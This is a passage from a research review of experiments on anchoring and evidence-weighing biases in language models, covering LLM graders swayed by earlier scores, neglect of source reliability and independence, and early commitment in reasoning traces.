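In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions covering two designs from psychology. In 60 of them, the model first answers whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given value (for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords) and then estimates the quantity. The other 40 put an irrelevant number before the question. For example, a prompt might mention that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then ask for a pelican's weight. They tested 11 models, asking most of them each question 100 times per condition.

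Huang and colleagues counted a comparison question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4. The average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B. They give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual range in people, and five of the 11 models averaged below that range. Across both designs, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B with reasoning switched on to about 61% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Irrelevant numbers had little effect on the strongest models, anchoring Qwen3-235B on 5% of the questions and GPT-4o on about 13%, but they anchored Llama-3.2-1B on 67.5%.

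The scoring may exaggerate anchoring. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchors still got a positive score. For the irrelevant numbers, they measured how much the answer changed in either direction, so a much lower estimate of a pelican's weight after reading about the slot machine's 114 would count as anchoring, although the estimate had moved away from 114. The anchors in the comparison questions may also be informative hints. People seldom ask whether a quantity is above or below an absurd value, so there is some reason to treat 2,500 as a plausible guess. Jhang's random-number version avoids this problem.

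Sampled answers can also miss small effects. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) uses the model's output probabilities instead. The experiment copies the 1974 design, including the wheel, and varies both the groups of countries and the anchors, which are always 55 points apart. Valencia-Clavijo computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and used them to calculate the average answer. For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "30%" and 0.3 to "40%", for an average of 33%. If a high anchor changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the average rises to 34.5%, but the most probable answer is still 30%.

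Most shifts were towards the anchor, though their size varied considerably among the six models. All six were small and old, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, so the method is more useful now than the figures. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question about African countries out of the overall results because the famous experiment might have been in the models' training data. The method is also limited when a model would normally reply with a sentence, because the rescaled probabilities then describe answers that it would rarely give.

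A model's confidence seems to affect its resistance to anchors more than its accuracy does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by Owusu and Feldman (2026) in which models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. A tester therefore can't identify vulnerable models by checking how often they answer correctly without an anchor. The pattern resembles the weighting formula above, in which a less certain reader gives an outside estimate more weight. The extra weight would be sensible if the anchor were informative, but an irrelevant number should get no weight at any level of confidence.

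### Whether stronger models anchor less

Findings differ on whether more capable models anchor less. In the SynAnchors results, larger models generally anchored less than small ones, and the two reasoning models anchored on the smallest shares of questions. Jhang cites a similar finding from *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which reasoning models anchored less in simulated price negotiations. But *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that hints biased GPT-4 and GPT-4o more consistently than GPT-3.5. Telling the models to reason step by step or to ignore the hint did not fully remove the bias.

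The hints themselves may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues describe the hints in Lou and Sun as facts and expert opinions, and a better model may be right to follow an expert more reliably. Lou and Sun's test is also affected by how much a model's answers vary between runs. It counts a model as biased on a question if its answers after the high and low hints differ significantly in the expected direction, so if two models shift by the same amount, the one with steadier answers will be counted as biased more often.

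Measuring anchoring is also harder when a model has already learned the answer, since a model that has learned how many fjords Norway has doesn't need to estimate. Huang and colleagues tried to choose questions whose answers the models had not learned. Jhang reused some of these questions alongside new ones, but found in a preliminary check that GPT-6.1 Sol and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash had learned too many of the answers, and so dropped the planned confirmatory tests of anchoring for those models. A newer model can therefore get a low index on an old set of questions without being any better at ignoring anchors.

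Comparing a reasoning model with a different model doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference in anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied how much the models deliberated and found that more deliberation did not change anchoring. Adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in five of seven models and on all five test questions. The reduction was small and just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057), and five questions are too few to settle whether the instruction works. Huang and colleagues had mixed results when they prompted two small models to set a standard for their thinking before answering. The share of anchored questions fell from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B.

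Susceptibility to anchoring can differ greatly even between models from the same company. In a pricing task, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of about 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other models gave the same price in every run, whichever anchor they saw. The anchor may still have shifted their output probabilities without changing the answer, as in the example above.

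These experiments are fairly good evidence that recent large models will ignore most numbers that a prompt labels as random, but much weaker evidence that longer reasoning will keep a number that looks relevant from biasing a model's answer.

### Scores that a grader has already seen

Developers often use language models to grade other models' text, a practice called *LLM-as-a-judge*. A system may have one model write a draft and a second model score it, then send the draft back for revision if the score is too low. The earlier score may still be in the grader's context when it receives the revised draft.

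Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether that score affects the next one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers of moderate to good quality. Each model graded every text under three conditions:

- In the baseline condition, the grader saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide.
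- In the revision condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision.
- In the score condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision, gave the number of the attempt and stated an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number between 0 and 3.99, although the prompt presented it as genuine. The text never changed, so an independent grader should have given the same average score in all three conditions. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in the score condition than in the baseline:

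| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, because the uncertainty range for its change in score includes zero. The increases in acceptance for the last two models could also be due to chance. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest Llama model shifted most and the middle one least. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, shifted too.

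The revision condition is included because a grader may become stricter even without seeing an earlier score. Calling a text a revision suggests that someone rejected the first version. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 in the baseline, 4.80 in the revision condition and 4.36 in the score condition. Of the total drop of 0.64, 0.20 appeared with the revision note alone. Without the revision condition, a researcher might attribute the whole drop to the earlier score.

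The remaining 0.44 may not come from the score alone either, because the score condition also adds an attempt number and changes the layout of that part of the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that separating these effects would require another condition with the same layout and an irrelevant number.

Another reason not to treat the whole drop as a pull towards the number is that, in the creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 responded to the presence of an earlier score but hardly at all to its value. The probability that the grade began with the digit 5 fell from 0.93 in the baseline to almost 0 in the score condition, and the digit 4 took its place. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no further difference. The anchoring index compares a high anchor with a low one, so here it would be close to 0 and wouldn't reflect the drop. A tester needs a condition with no anchor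 to detect this kind of shift.

On a summary about relativity, by contrast, GPT-4.1's grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. A warning to disregard earlier scores and revision details reduced this slope to about 0, but the grade was still 0.46 lower than in the baseline with the same warning, compared with a drop of 0.43 without the warning. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased the slope to 0.51 and the drop to 0.63. These results come from one model and one text, but they show that a warning can remove the effect of the earlier score's value without restoring the original grade.

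Every earlier score in the main experiment was below the acceptance mark, while most of the texts were good enough to get a higher grade. Graders would therefore give lower grades whether they anchored on the earlier score or just became stricter in general. Showing some graders a high earlier score, such as 4.9, would help distinguish the two effects, because anchoring should then raise the grade of a mediocre text.

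Some influence from an earlier score could be reasonable when the goal is a single best estimate of quality. Such a score is normally evidence because the previous grader, unlike the wheel, has read the task and an earlier draft, and the models had no way of knowing that these scores were random. But a second grading is usually meant to give a judgment that does not depend on the first. If the second grader moves towards the first score, and the system then treats the two grades as separate opinions, it counts the first one twice. This is the same mistake as counting a neighbour's repeated complaint about the well as new evidence.

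The effect also appeared with labels instead of numbers. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reclassify 222 messages that an older classifier in a company's compliance system had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them in the baseline, 23.0% when told only that this was a new attempt, and 11.3% when the prompt included the old, wrong label. So mentioning a new attempt did no harm on its own. For another group of messages, whose original labels were correct, they put a wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly in the baseline, and it switched 17 of them to the wrong label it was given.

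The warning worked better on this second group than on the summary. Without the warning, a wrong label in the prompt lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, whereas with it accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. The same instruction helped in one task but not in the other, so a developer can't assume it will work in a new one. If the grader doesn't need the earlier score, leaving it out of the prompt is safer.

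### Asking for several estimates

If the anchor can't be removed, one possible remedy is to ask for more than one estimate. Psychologists have found that the average of one person's several guesses can be more accurate than a single guess. Jhang tested a version of this on language models, which gave five estimates in one response, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. The final answer was the weighted average.

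With five estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index for random anchors fell from about 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. These figures are descriptive averages, not results of confirmatory tests, but they are reason enough not to treat the method as a general cure. The planned test on Claude Sonnet 5.5 found no significant difference, which does not prove that the format had no effect.

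Averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If an anchor raises each of five estimates by 60, it raises their average by 60. The people in the psychological experiments made their guesses at separate times, but a model writes all five in one response, so each can depend on the ones before it. Any benefit must therefore come from the model producing different estimates when asked for five, as Qwen3-8B evidently did.

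A later experiment by Jhang, on errors in probability more generally, supports this distinction. Asking for weights increased the average error on Bayesian problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights to average the same estimates, instead of counting each estimate equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. The error therefore rose mainly because the request changed the estimates themselves.

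The order in which the model writes the estimates may also matter. In a pilot with GPT-4o-mini, asking for five estimates in any order raised the average error on story problems from 10.9 to 19.3 percentage points. When the model gave its best estimate first and then five more in ascending order, the average error was 7.3 points. Each figure comes from only four problems.

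## Evidence quality and priority errors

A model that gives gossip more weight than laboratory results, regardless of the order in which they appear, will pass every order test. To catch this error, a tester has to know which evidence is stronger and check whether the model gives it more weight.

In this report, a *priority error* is a conclusion in which weaker evidence outweighs stronger evidence. The term is not an established one. The exact test compares the summed log-likelihood ratios of the items for a claim with the sum for the items against it. The belief should move from the prior towards the side with the larger total, and a priority error occurs when it moves towards the other. In the well example, the two complaints together favour contamination by a factor of 4, and the laboratory result opposes it by a factor of 10. Starting from even odds, any final probability of contamination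 above 0.5 is a priority error. A final probability of 0.39 gives the laboratory result too little weight, but it is not a priority error because the belief has still moved in the right direction.

The definition compares totals because many weak pieces of evidence can properly outweigh one strong piece. Four independent complaints would together favour contamination by a factor of 16, and a reader would then be right to doubt the laboratory.

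Priority errors and order effects can occur independently. If a reader treats each complaint as worth 4 when it is worth 2, the final odds are 4 × 4 × 1/10 = 1.6, a probability of 0.62, whatever the order. This is a priority error without an order effect. If the reader instead uses the correct value of 2 but keeps only 80% of the accumulated log-odds at each step (*a* = 0.8, *b* = 1 in the updating equation from the first section), the final probability is 0.21 when the laboratory result comes last and 0.44 when it comes first. Order changes the reader's confidence, but there is no priority error because the laboratory result outweighs the neighbours' complaints in both cases.

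### What makes evidence strong

The likelihood ratio puts the strength of an item in one number, but several things determine that number, and an experimenter can vary them separately. Here is how six of them affect a clean test result, which has a ratio of 1/10 in the original example:

| Part of quality | Change to the example | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Source reliability | There is a one-in-five chance that the laboratory reported at random | about 1/5 |
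| Method | The test misses half of all contaminated wells | about 5/9 |
| Sample size | Two separate samples are both clean, with independent errors | 1/100 |
| Independence | A second report merely quotes the first | still 1/10 |
| Relevance | The test detects only lead, and the question is about bacteria | about 1 |
| Directness | The laboratory tested the well next door | about 1/2 |

The last row assumes that the well next door is contaminated with probability 0.7 if this one is and 0.3 if it isn't. The test is as good as before, but its result is much weaker evidence about this well because the link between the two wells is uncertain.

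A source's reputation and the quality of its method can favor different conclusions. Suppose a famous research institute declares a well safe and reports using a test that misses half of all contaminated wells, while a village laboratory with no reputation finds contamination using a much better test. The institute's reputation is a reason to believe that it reported its result honestly, but it doesn't make the test more sensitive, so the village laboratory's result should usually prevail. The case is hard because reputation is also evidence about whatever the report leaves out, such as how carefully someone took the sample. A reader who knows only the institute's name can reasonably use it as a guide to the method, but the name should add little once the report describes the method in full.

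Copied reports are hard to weigh because they add evidence only to the extent that the people copying them checked the claim, and the copies seldom show how much checking was done. Suppose five websites state that the well is contaminated, and all five took the claim from one blog post with a likelihood ratio of 2. If no editor checked the claim, the five pages add nothing to that 2. But suppose each editor who sees the post independently reprints it with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Each reprint then multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and the five together bring it to about 15.

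### Recognising the better source and using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models can tell which source is more reliable and, separately, whether that affects their answers. In their fictional scenarios, two sources give conflicting reports about something like the location of an object. Seven of one source's eight earlier reports had turned out to be correct, but only four of the other's. The experiment then swaps the two records and leaves everything else alone. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the swap changed the model's choice:

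$$\Delta=\Pr(\text{chooses B}\mid \text{B's source has the better record})-\Pr(\text{chooses B}\mid \text{A's source has the better record})$$

In a separate conversation, they asked which source had the better record, so that answering one question couldn't influence the other. They did not mark either choice as correct, because the conflict stays unresolved, but eight earlier reports still provide some information. If only two answers are possible and every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the answer from the source with the better record. With nothing else to separate the reports, a good reasoner should side with that source every time, which gives a Δ of 100 percentage points.

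A little algebra turns Δ into something easier to read. Averaged over the two versions, the share of choices that follow the better record is (1 + Δ)/2. The table gives that share for seven of the 13 models, along with the effect of changing the order of the reports in a related test:

| Model | Identifies the better record | Δ (points) | Choices following it | Size of text-order effect (points) |
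|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 94% | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 87% | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 67% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 53% | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 50% | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 50% | 8.2 |

All seven models can identify the better record, but three of them follow it only about half the time. By the definition above, the other half of their choices are priority errors, though fairly mild ones, since eight reports is a short record. Claude Opus 4.7 sides with the worse source a third of the time, but an order test would have shown almost no problem because its text-order effect is close to zero.

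The models also differ in which cues they use. GPT-5.4 hardly responds to past accuracy, but its choices change by 70.2 points when the reports come from separate original observations instead of a shared one. GPT-6 Sol's choices change by only 0.7 points in that test, but by 42.3 points in another test of independence that arranges the reports differently. A tester therefore can't measure how much weight a model gives to independence in one test and assume the result holds in others.

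Zhang and colleagues also varied what they call evidence quality by removing part of the label identifying the object a record is about. In this report's terms, this is closer to relevance, because a record with an incomplete label may concern something else. No model's choices changed by more than about 15 points, and GPT-6 Sol's changed by 4.8. These figures may understate the label's influence, because if a source's track record already determines every choice, a weaker cue can shift the model's confidence without changing its answer.

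Some of the neglect is easy to reduce. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised Δ from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Presenting the same facts as a ledger gave no further gain, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised Δ to 64.4. Qwen3.6-27B reached 65.0 with the same additions, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 throughout. In the control condition, adding irrelevant material of similar length cut the text-order effect in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so a prompt may reduce order effects without improving how the model weighs evidence.

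### Statistics that cannot be right

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested method and source together. They showed six models a workplace conversation in which four people or organisations gave conflicting estimates of, for example, the share of customers a company keeps. Depending on the version, one of them, the focal source, made a bare claim, described a sensible method, or added statistics that were either valid or impossible.

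One impossible version reported that 75% of 2,400 customers stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error of such a percentage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{2400}}\approx 0.9\text{ percentage points,}$$

so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the one reported would need around eight million customers.

To measure how far the model followed the focal source, Pradhan and Goley used the *Source Preference Index* (SPI):

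$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\hat{y}-c}{a-c}$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the focal source's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources that take a side. An index of 0 means the estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means it equals the focal source's figure. In one conversation, the others averaged about 82% and the focal source's figure was 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the interval as suspiciously tight in its reasoning trace, then gave a final estimate of 52–55%, which is an SPI between 0.82 and 0.91.

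No single value of the index is correct, because a careful study may deserve more weight than three bare opinions. The index also depends on which sources agree with each other. Suppose the model answers 60% in that conversation, for an SPI of 0.67. If one of the other three sources had also given 49%, *c* would drop to 71 and the same answer would give an SPI of 0.5. Pradhan and Goley therefore compare only versions in which the same number of sources agree with the focal one.

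Adding valid statistics to a description of the focal source's method made the source more influential, and adding impossible statistics produced about 74% of that increase. This is an error whatever the proper SPI is, because an impossible interval gives readers no reason to trust the source more. They might ignore the interval as a typing error, but if it makes them suspicious, they should trust the source less. Anchoring on a precise number doesn't fully explain the effect. When Pradhan and Goley asked which source was most credible, without asking for an estimate, the models chose the focal source 76–100% of the time when it gave impossible statistics, compared with 7–36% when it made a bare claim.

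The models responded somewhat to method. When the focal source described a technically worded procedure that didn't suit the question, it had little more influence than when it made a bare claim. But the models missed the mismatch between a sensible method and its numbers. In the customer example they were able to detect it, since every model identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when asked to review the claim by itself. In the conversation, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the interval in 29% of its reasoning traces and still endorsed the source in about half of those. The marketing example is weaker evidence that models neglect what they know, because its impossible *p*-value takes some knowledge of statistics to spot, and no model identified it more than 23% of the time even in isolation.

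Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist naming the exact statistical checks to make, and concluded that it made them sceptical of valid and impossible statistics alike. In some models, however, the checklist seems to have been somewhat selective. GPT-5.4's SPI fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 0.39 and 0.18 respectively. In Qwen 32B, the checklist raised the influence of both. In practice, writing such a checklist requires already knowing what is wrong with the evidence.

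### Repetition and independence

Often a model has no track record like the ones in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, only the source's name. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open-weight models respond to names alone. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. They recorded the probability of each answer without sources, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not rely on prior knowledge of them.

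On the whole, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social-media users. That is a defensible ranking when nothing else is known. But it gave way when Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from social media. They presented the agreement in three ways:

- When two users each had their own copy of the table, support shifted by 33.9 points on average compared with a single copy, and every model now favoured social media.
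- When the same user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points, and every model again favoured social media.
- When a single table named both users, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models kept their preference for the government.

The sizes of the shifts are almost the reverse of what they should be. A second user who agrees may add independent evidence, while a second copy of one user's text adds none. Yet the models responded strongly to a second copy and hardly at all to a second name. Schuster and colleagues averaged over every order of the tables, so the reversal isn't an order effect but a priority error caused by counting the same evidence twice.

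Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but mostly not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning the small model Gemma-3-4B on pairs of prompts with and without repetition, together with an instruction about credibility, removed up to 79% of the effect. The models tested were older, had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and had to answer without a reasoning trace, so the size of the effect in current reasoning models is unknown.

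In practice, copies are seldom word for word. In the GroupQA experiments described earlier, Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. The models switched answers on 70–77% of the questions when the documents were paraphrases of a single one, and on 63–68% when they were distinct. Distinct documents changed answers sooner, though. When Llama-3.1-70B switched, it needed an average of 1.27 distinct documents, compared with 1.67 paraphrases. If the context already held one document on each side, repetition had less effect, and distinct documents were more effective than paraphrases for Llama.

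These figures don't quite prove that the models mistook repetition for agreement, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were raw web text. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured text generated by language models, so smoother prose may explain part of the gap. Even giving the two sets equal weight would be a fault, since nine rewordings of a document add almost nothing to it.

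Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words of evidence from one document to four small models, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record, again without changing the words, reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. A retrieval system that cuts long pages into chunks therefore gives those pages extra weight.

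Part of that effect came from the extra headers and identifiers that four records need. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions six slots with the same headers and total length, the effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points but remained positive in all 16 comparisons. Results were less consistent in a further experiment with invented product reviews, where splitting one source's text into four records helped that source in three models and hurt it in Mistral-7B.

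The same experiment shows how averaging can hide an order effect. In Qwen3-8B, presenting four independent sources separately instead of merging them changed their influence by +41.4 points in one order and −49.9 in the other, for an average of only −4.3. Averaging over orders is a sensible way to remove the effect of position from a comparison, but a tester should also report each order separately.

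Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ross and colleagues (2026) in which duplicates and paraphrases did little to improve answer accuracy, while more diverse documents improved it a great deal. This is compatible with studies finding that repetition sways models, because a copy can make a model favour one side of a dispute without supplying a fact the model lacks.

Ignoring dependence between sources counts as a model's error only if the dependence could be detected from its input. Liu and colleagues prove that when independent sources and copies produce exactly the same text, no rule that reads only the text can tell them apart. A fair test of independence must therefore state where each report came from or make the copying visible, as the repeated tables do.

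### How much evidence stands behind a belief

Sample size is easy to overlook because it need not change the current answer. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li and colleagues call what a belief predicts its *content* and the amount of evidence it is worth its *weight*. In the earlier coin example, one more head should raise the estimate to 0.60 after one head in two tosses, but only to 0.51 after twenty in forty. (These figures come from (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the probability of another head after *k* heads in *n* tosses if every bias was equally likely beforehand.)

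Li and colleagues calculated the weight by varying the proportions of heads in the old evidence and in *m* new tosses, then fitting a line to the model's estimates. If *a* is the slope on the old proportion and *S* the slope on the new one, the weight is

$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64. If a model's slopes are 0.5 and 0.4, it gives its 64 old tosses only as much weight as 20 new ones. Thirty new tosses could then outweigh the 64 old ones, which would be a priority error even though the model's estimate was correct before the new evidence came.

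The earlier comparison of written records with summaries showed that this weight depends on the form of the evidence. It also doesn't scale properly with the stated sample size, at least in small models. When a summary reported 64 tosses instead of 8, its weight should have grown eightfold. In the three smallest models it changed by a factor of 0.7 to 3.5, and in Qwen3.8-27B it grew fifteenfold. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full record. Claude's result includes a reasoning step that users can't switch off, and the earlier result on written counts suggests this step may explain it.

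An agent that condenses its notes to save space can therefore keep the right conclusion and lose track of how firmly to hold it.

### When evidence conflicts with what a model knows

A model can be justified in ignoring a good source if its training has already given it a lot of information on the subject, since a Bayesian with a strong prior should resist contrary evidence. This may justify some of the GroupQA results, because a model that rarely changes its answer about nuclear power may have been trained on more information about it than ten web pages contain. It can't justify the results from Zhang and colleagues or Schuster and colleagues, who used invented facts that the models could not have learned about in training.

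Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, provide a way to test the defence. They first measured the probability *q* that a model gave to each possible answer, then showed it a candidate answer *v* from a tool or a user and measured the new probability *p*. Their model of the change, for *v* against any other answer *y*, is

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{p(y)}=\lambda\,\log\frac{q(v)}{q(y)}+\phi$$

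*φ* is the effect of the new evidence, and *λ* is the weight the model gives to its own prior. Kawada and Kellis write *λ* as 1 + *a*. A Bayesian has a *λ* of exactly 1, and a model that counts its prior knowledge more than once would have a higher value.

On arithmetic problems, all nine models measured had *λ* values between 0.20 and 0.65. They gave their own knowledge too little weight, which is the opposite of the defence's premise. Suppose a model considers the right answer 100 times as probable as a wrong one, and a calculator then reports the wrong one. If the report multiplies the odds on the wrong answer by 20, a Bayesian should end with odds of 20/100, a probability of 0.17. With a *λ* of 0.4, the prior odds on the wrong answer rise from 1/100 to about 1/6, and its final probability rises to 0.76. If the model's own knowledge counts as evidence, this is a priority error in favour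 of the tool.

Being able to recognize a wrong answer did not reliably stop the models from adopting it. On logic problems, models that had correctly judged a proposed answer invalid when asked only to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when it was presented as evidence. On some scientific problems the rate reached 99.4%. When a model behaves this way, its own verdict on the answer has almost no effect on what it does, so it isn't weighing its knowledge against the source. Pradhan and Goley's models behaved similarly with impossible intervals.

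The equation has the same form as the updating equation in the first section, with *λ* in place of *a*, so a low *λ* should also produce a recency effect. Kawada and Kellis report order effects of the kind their equation predicts when evidence arrives in sequence.

How much harm this does depends on the model as well as the source. Suppose a model always adopts the answer of a tool that is right 80% of the time. The tool helps if the model alone would be right 60% of the time, but makes it worse if the model alone would be right 95% of the time. Kawada and Kellis found this reversal in their experiments. They also found that wrong answers were more persuasive when they matched mistakes the model was already inclined to make. A second model trained on similar data may well share those mistakes, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

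## Early commitment within a model's own reasoning

A wrong answer can influence a model even when no tool or user suggests it, because the model can write it itself. Suppose a model reads the three items about the well and starts its reasoning trace with "The odd taste points to contamination." Every token it writes afterwards depends on that sentence as well as on the complaints and the laboratory result. The sentence is a *self-generated anchor*, a starting judgment that the model produced and that can influence the rest of its reasoning.

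The sentence adds no evidence, because the model derived it from complaints already in its context. A model that treats it as new evidence counts the complaints twice, just as if a neighbour had repeated them. Still, a trace is useful only because later steps build on earlier ones, and a model that has worked out a sum should use the result.

*Early commitment* means settling on an answer before taking the relevant evidence or reasoning into account. Studies of it test three different claims:

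- The first step of the trace predicts whether the final answer will be right.
- The model has its answer before the trace begins.
- From some point on, further text no longer affects the answer.

Any of these can be true without the others. A wrong first step can make a calculation wrong long before the model has any answer, and a model that starts without an answer can settle on one halfway through and then write pages of reasoning that don't change it.

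### Stopping a trace and asking for the answer

To find out when a model settles, researchers cut a finished trace at successive points, close the reasoning there and make the model answer at once. A cut at the very start gives the answer without any reasoning. Write $a_k$ for the answer at cut *k* and $a_n$ for the answer after the full trace. The *commitment point* is the first cut after which the answer never changes:

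$$k^*=\min\{k : a_j=a_n \text{ for every } j\ge k\}$$

Suppose we cut a reasoning trace at the start, one third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end, and the model answers B, A, A, A. The commitment point is the cut at one third. The model's answer changed from B to A during the first third of the trace, and the last two thirds did not change it. If the answers were B, A, B, A, the commitment point would be the end of the trace, even though A first appeared at one third.

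This difference affects published figures. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. It counts from the first match, so a model that reached A, switched to B and returned to A would seem to have settled earlier than it did. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) requires the correct answer to persist through every later cut. It finds that commitment in arithmetic traces comes near the end, even where a model can sometimes produce the right answer from the prompt alone.

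A forced answer also shows only what the model would say if it had to stop, which can differ greatly from what it would say if it continued. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) chose 90 points in traces where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, already had the right answer to a competition mathematics problem. They then inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

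A model can change its answer and change it back between two cuts in a reasoning trace, so widely spaced cuts can miss both changes. A token limit can also end a trace before any answer appears, an artefact that nearly reversed the conclusion of *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026).

### How much depends on the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, tested the first claim on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. They sampled 64 traces per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and kept the 38 problems that it solved only some of the time. They cut each trace after its first step and asked the model for an answer. When that answer was wrong, the full trace's accuracy was 40% lower on average. The correlation between a correct first answer and a correct final one was 0.60.

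Difficulty could explain part of that correlation, since both answers are more likely to be right on an easy problem, but the drop was still 33% among the easiest problems and 43% among the hardest. Even so, a bad first step may predict failure without causing it. *AbductionBench* (2026), which had eight models infer explanations from evidence, found that incorrect traces had more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the models had settled on a hypothesis. A model that misunderstands a problem may start and finish badly without anchoring on its first guess.

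Liao and colleagues therefore also changed the first step directly. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they changed any remaining mention of the correct answer by 1 or 10. They then added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue. Final accuracy was as follows:

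| Model | Correct first step | Altered first step | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.0% | 46.6% | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 64.4% | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100.0% | 74.7% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0% | 78.7% | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100.0% | 85.8% | 14.2 |

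Here the altered number caused the errors, because nothing else differed between the two versions. Liao and colleagues conclude that people have overestimated how well models correct themselves. The table also supports a milder reading, because the three largest models recovered about three quarters of the time or more. An almost complete solution with one wrong number is more persuasive than most first thoughts, so the drops probably overstate the effect of an ordinary bad start.

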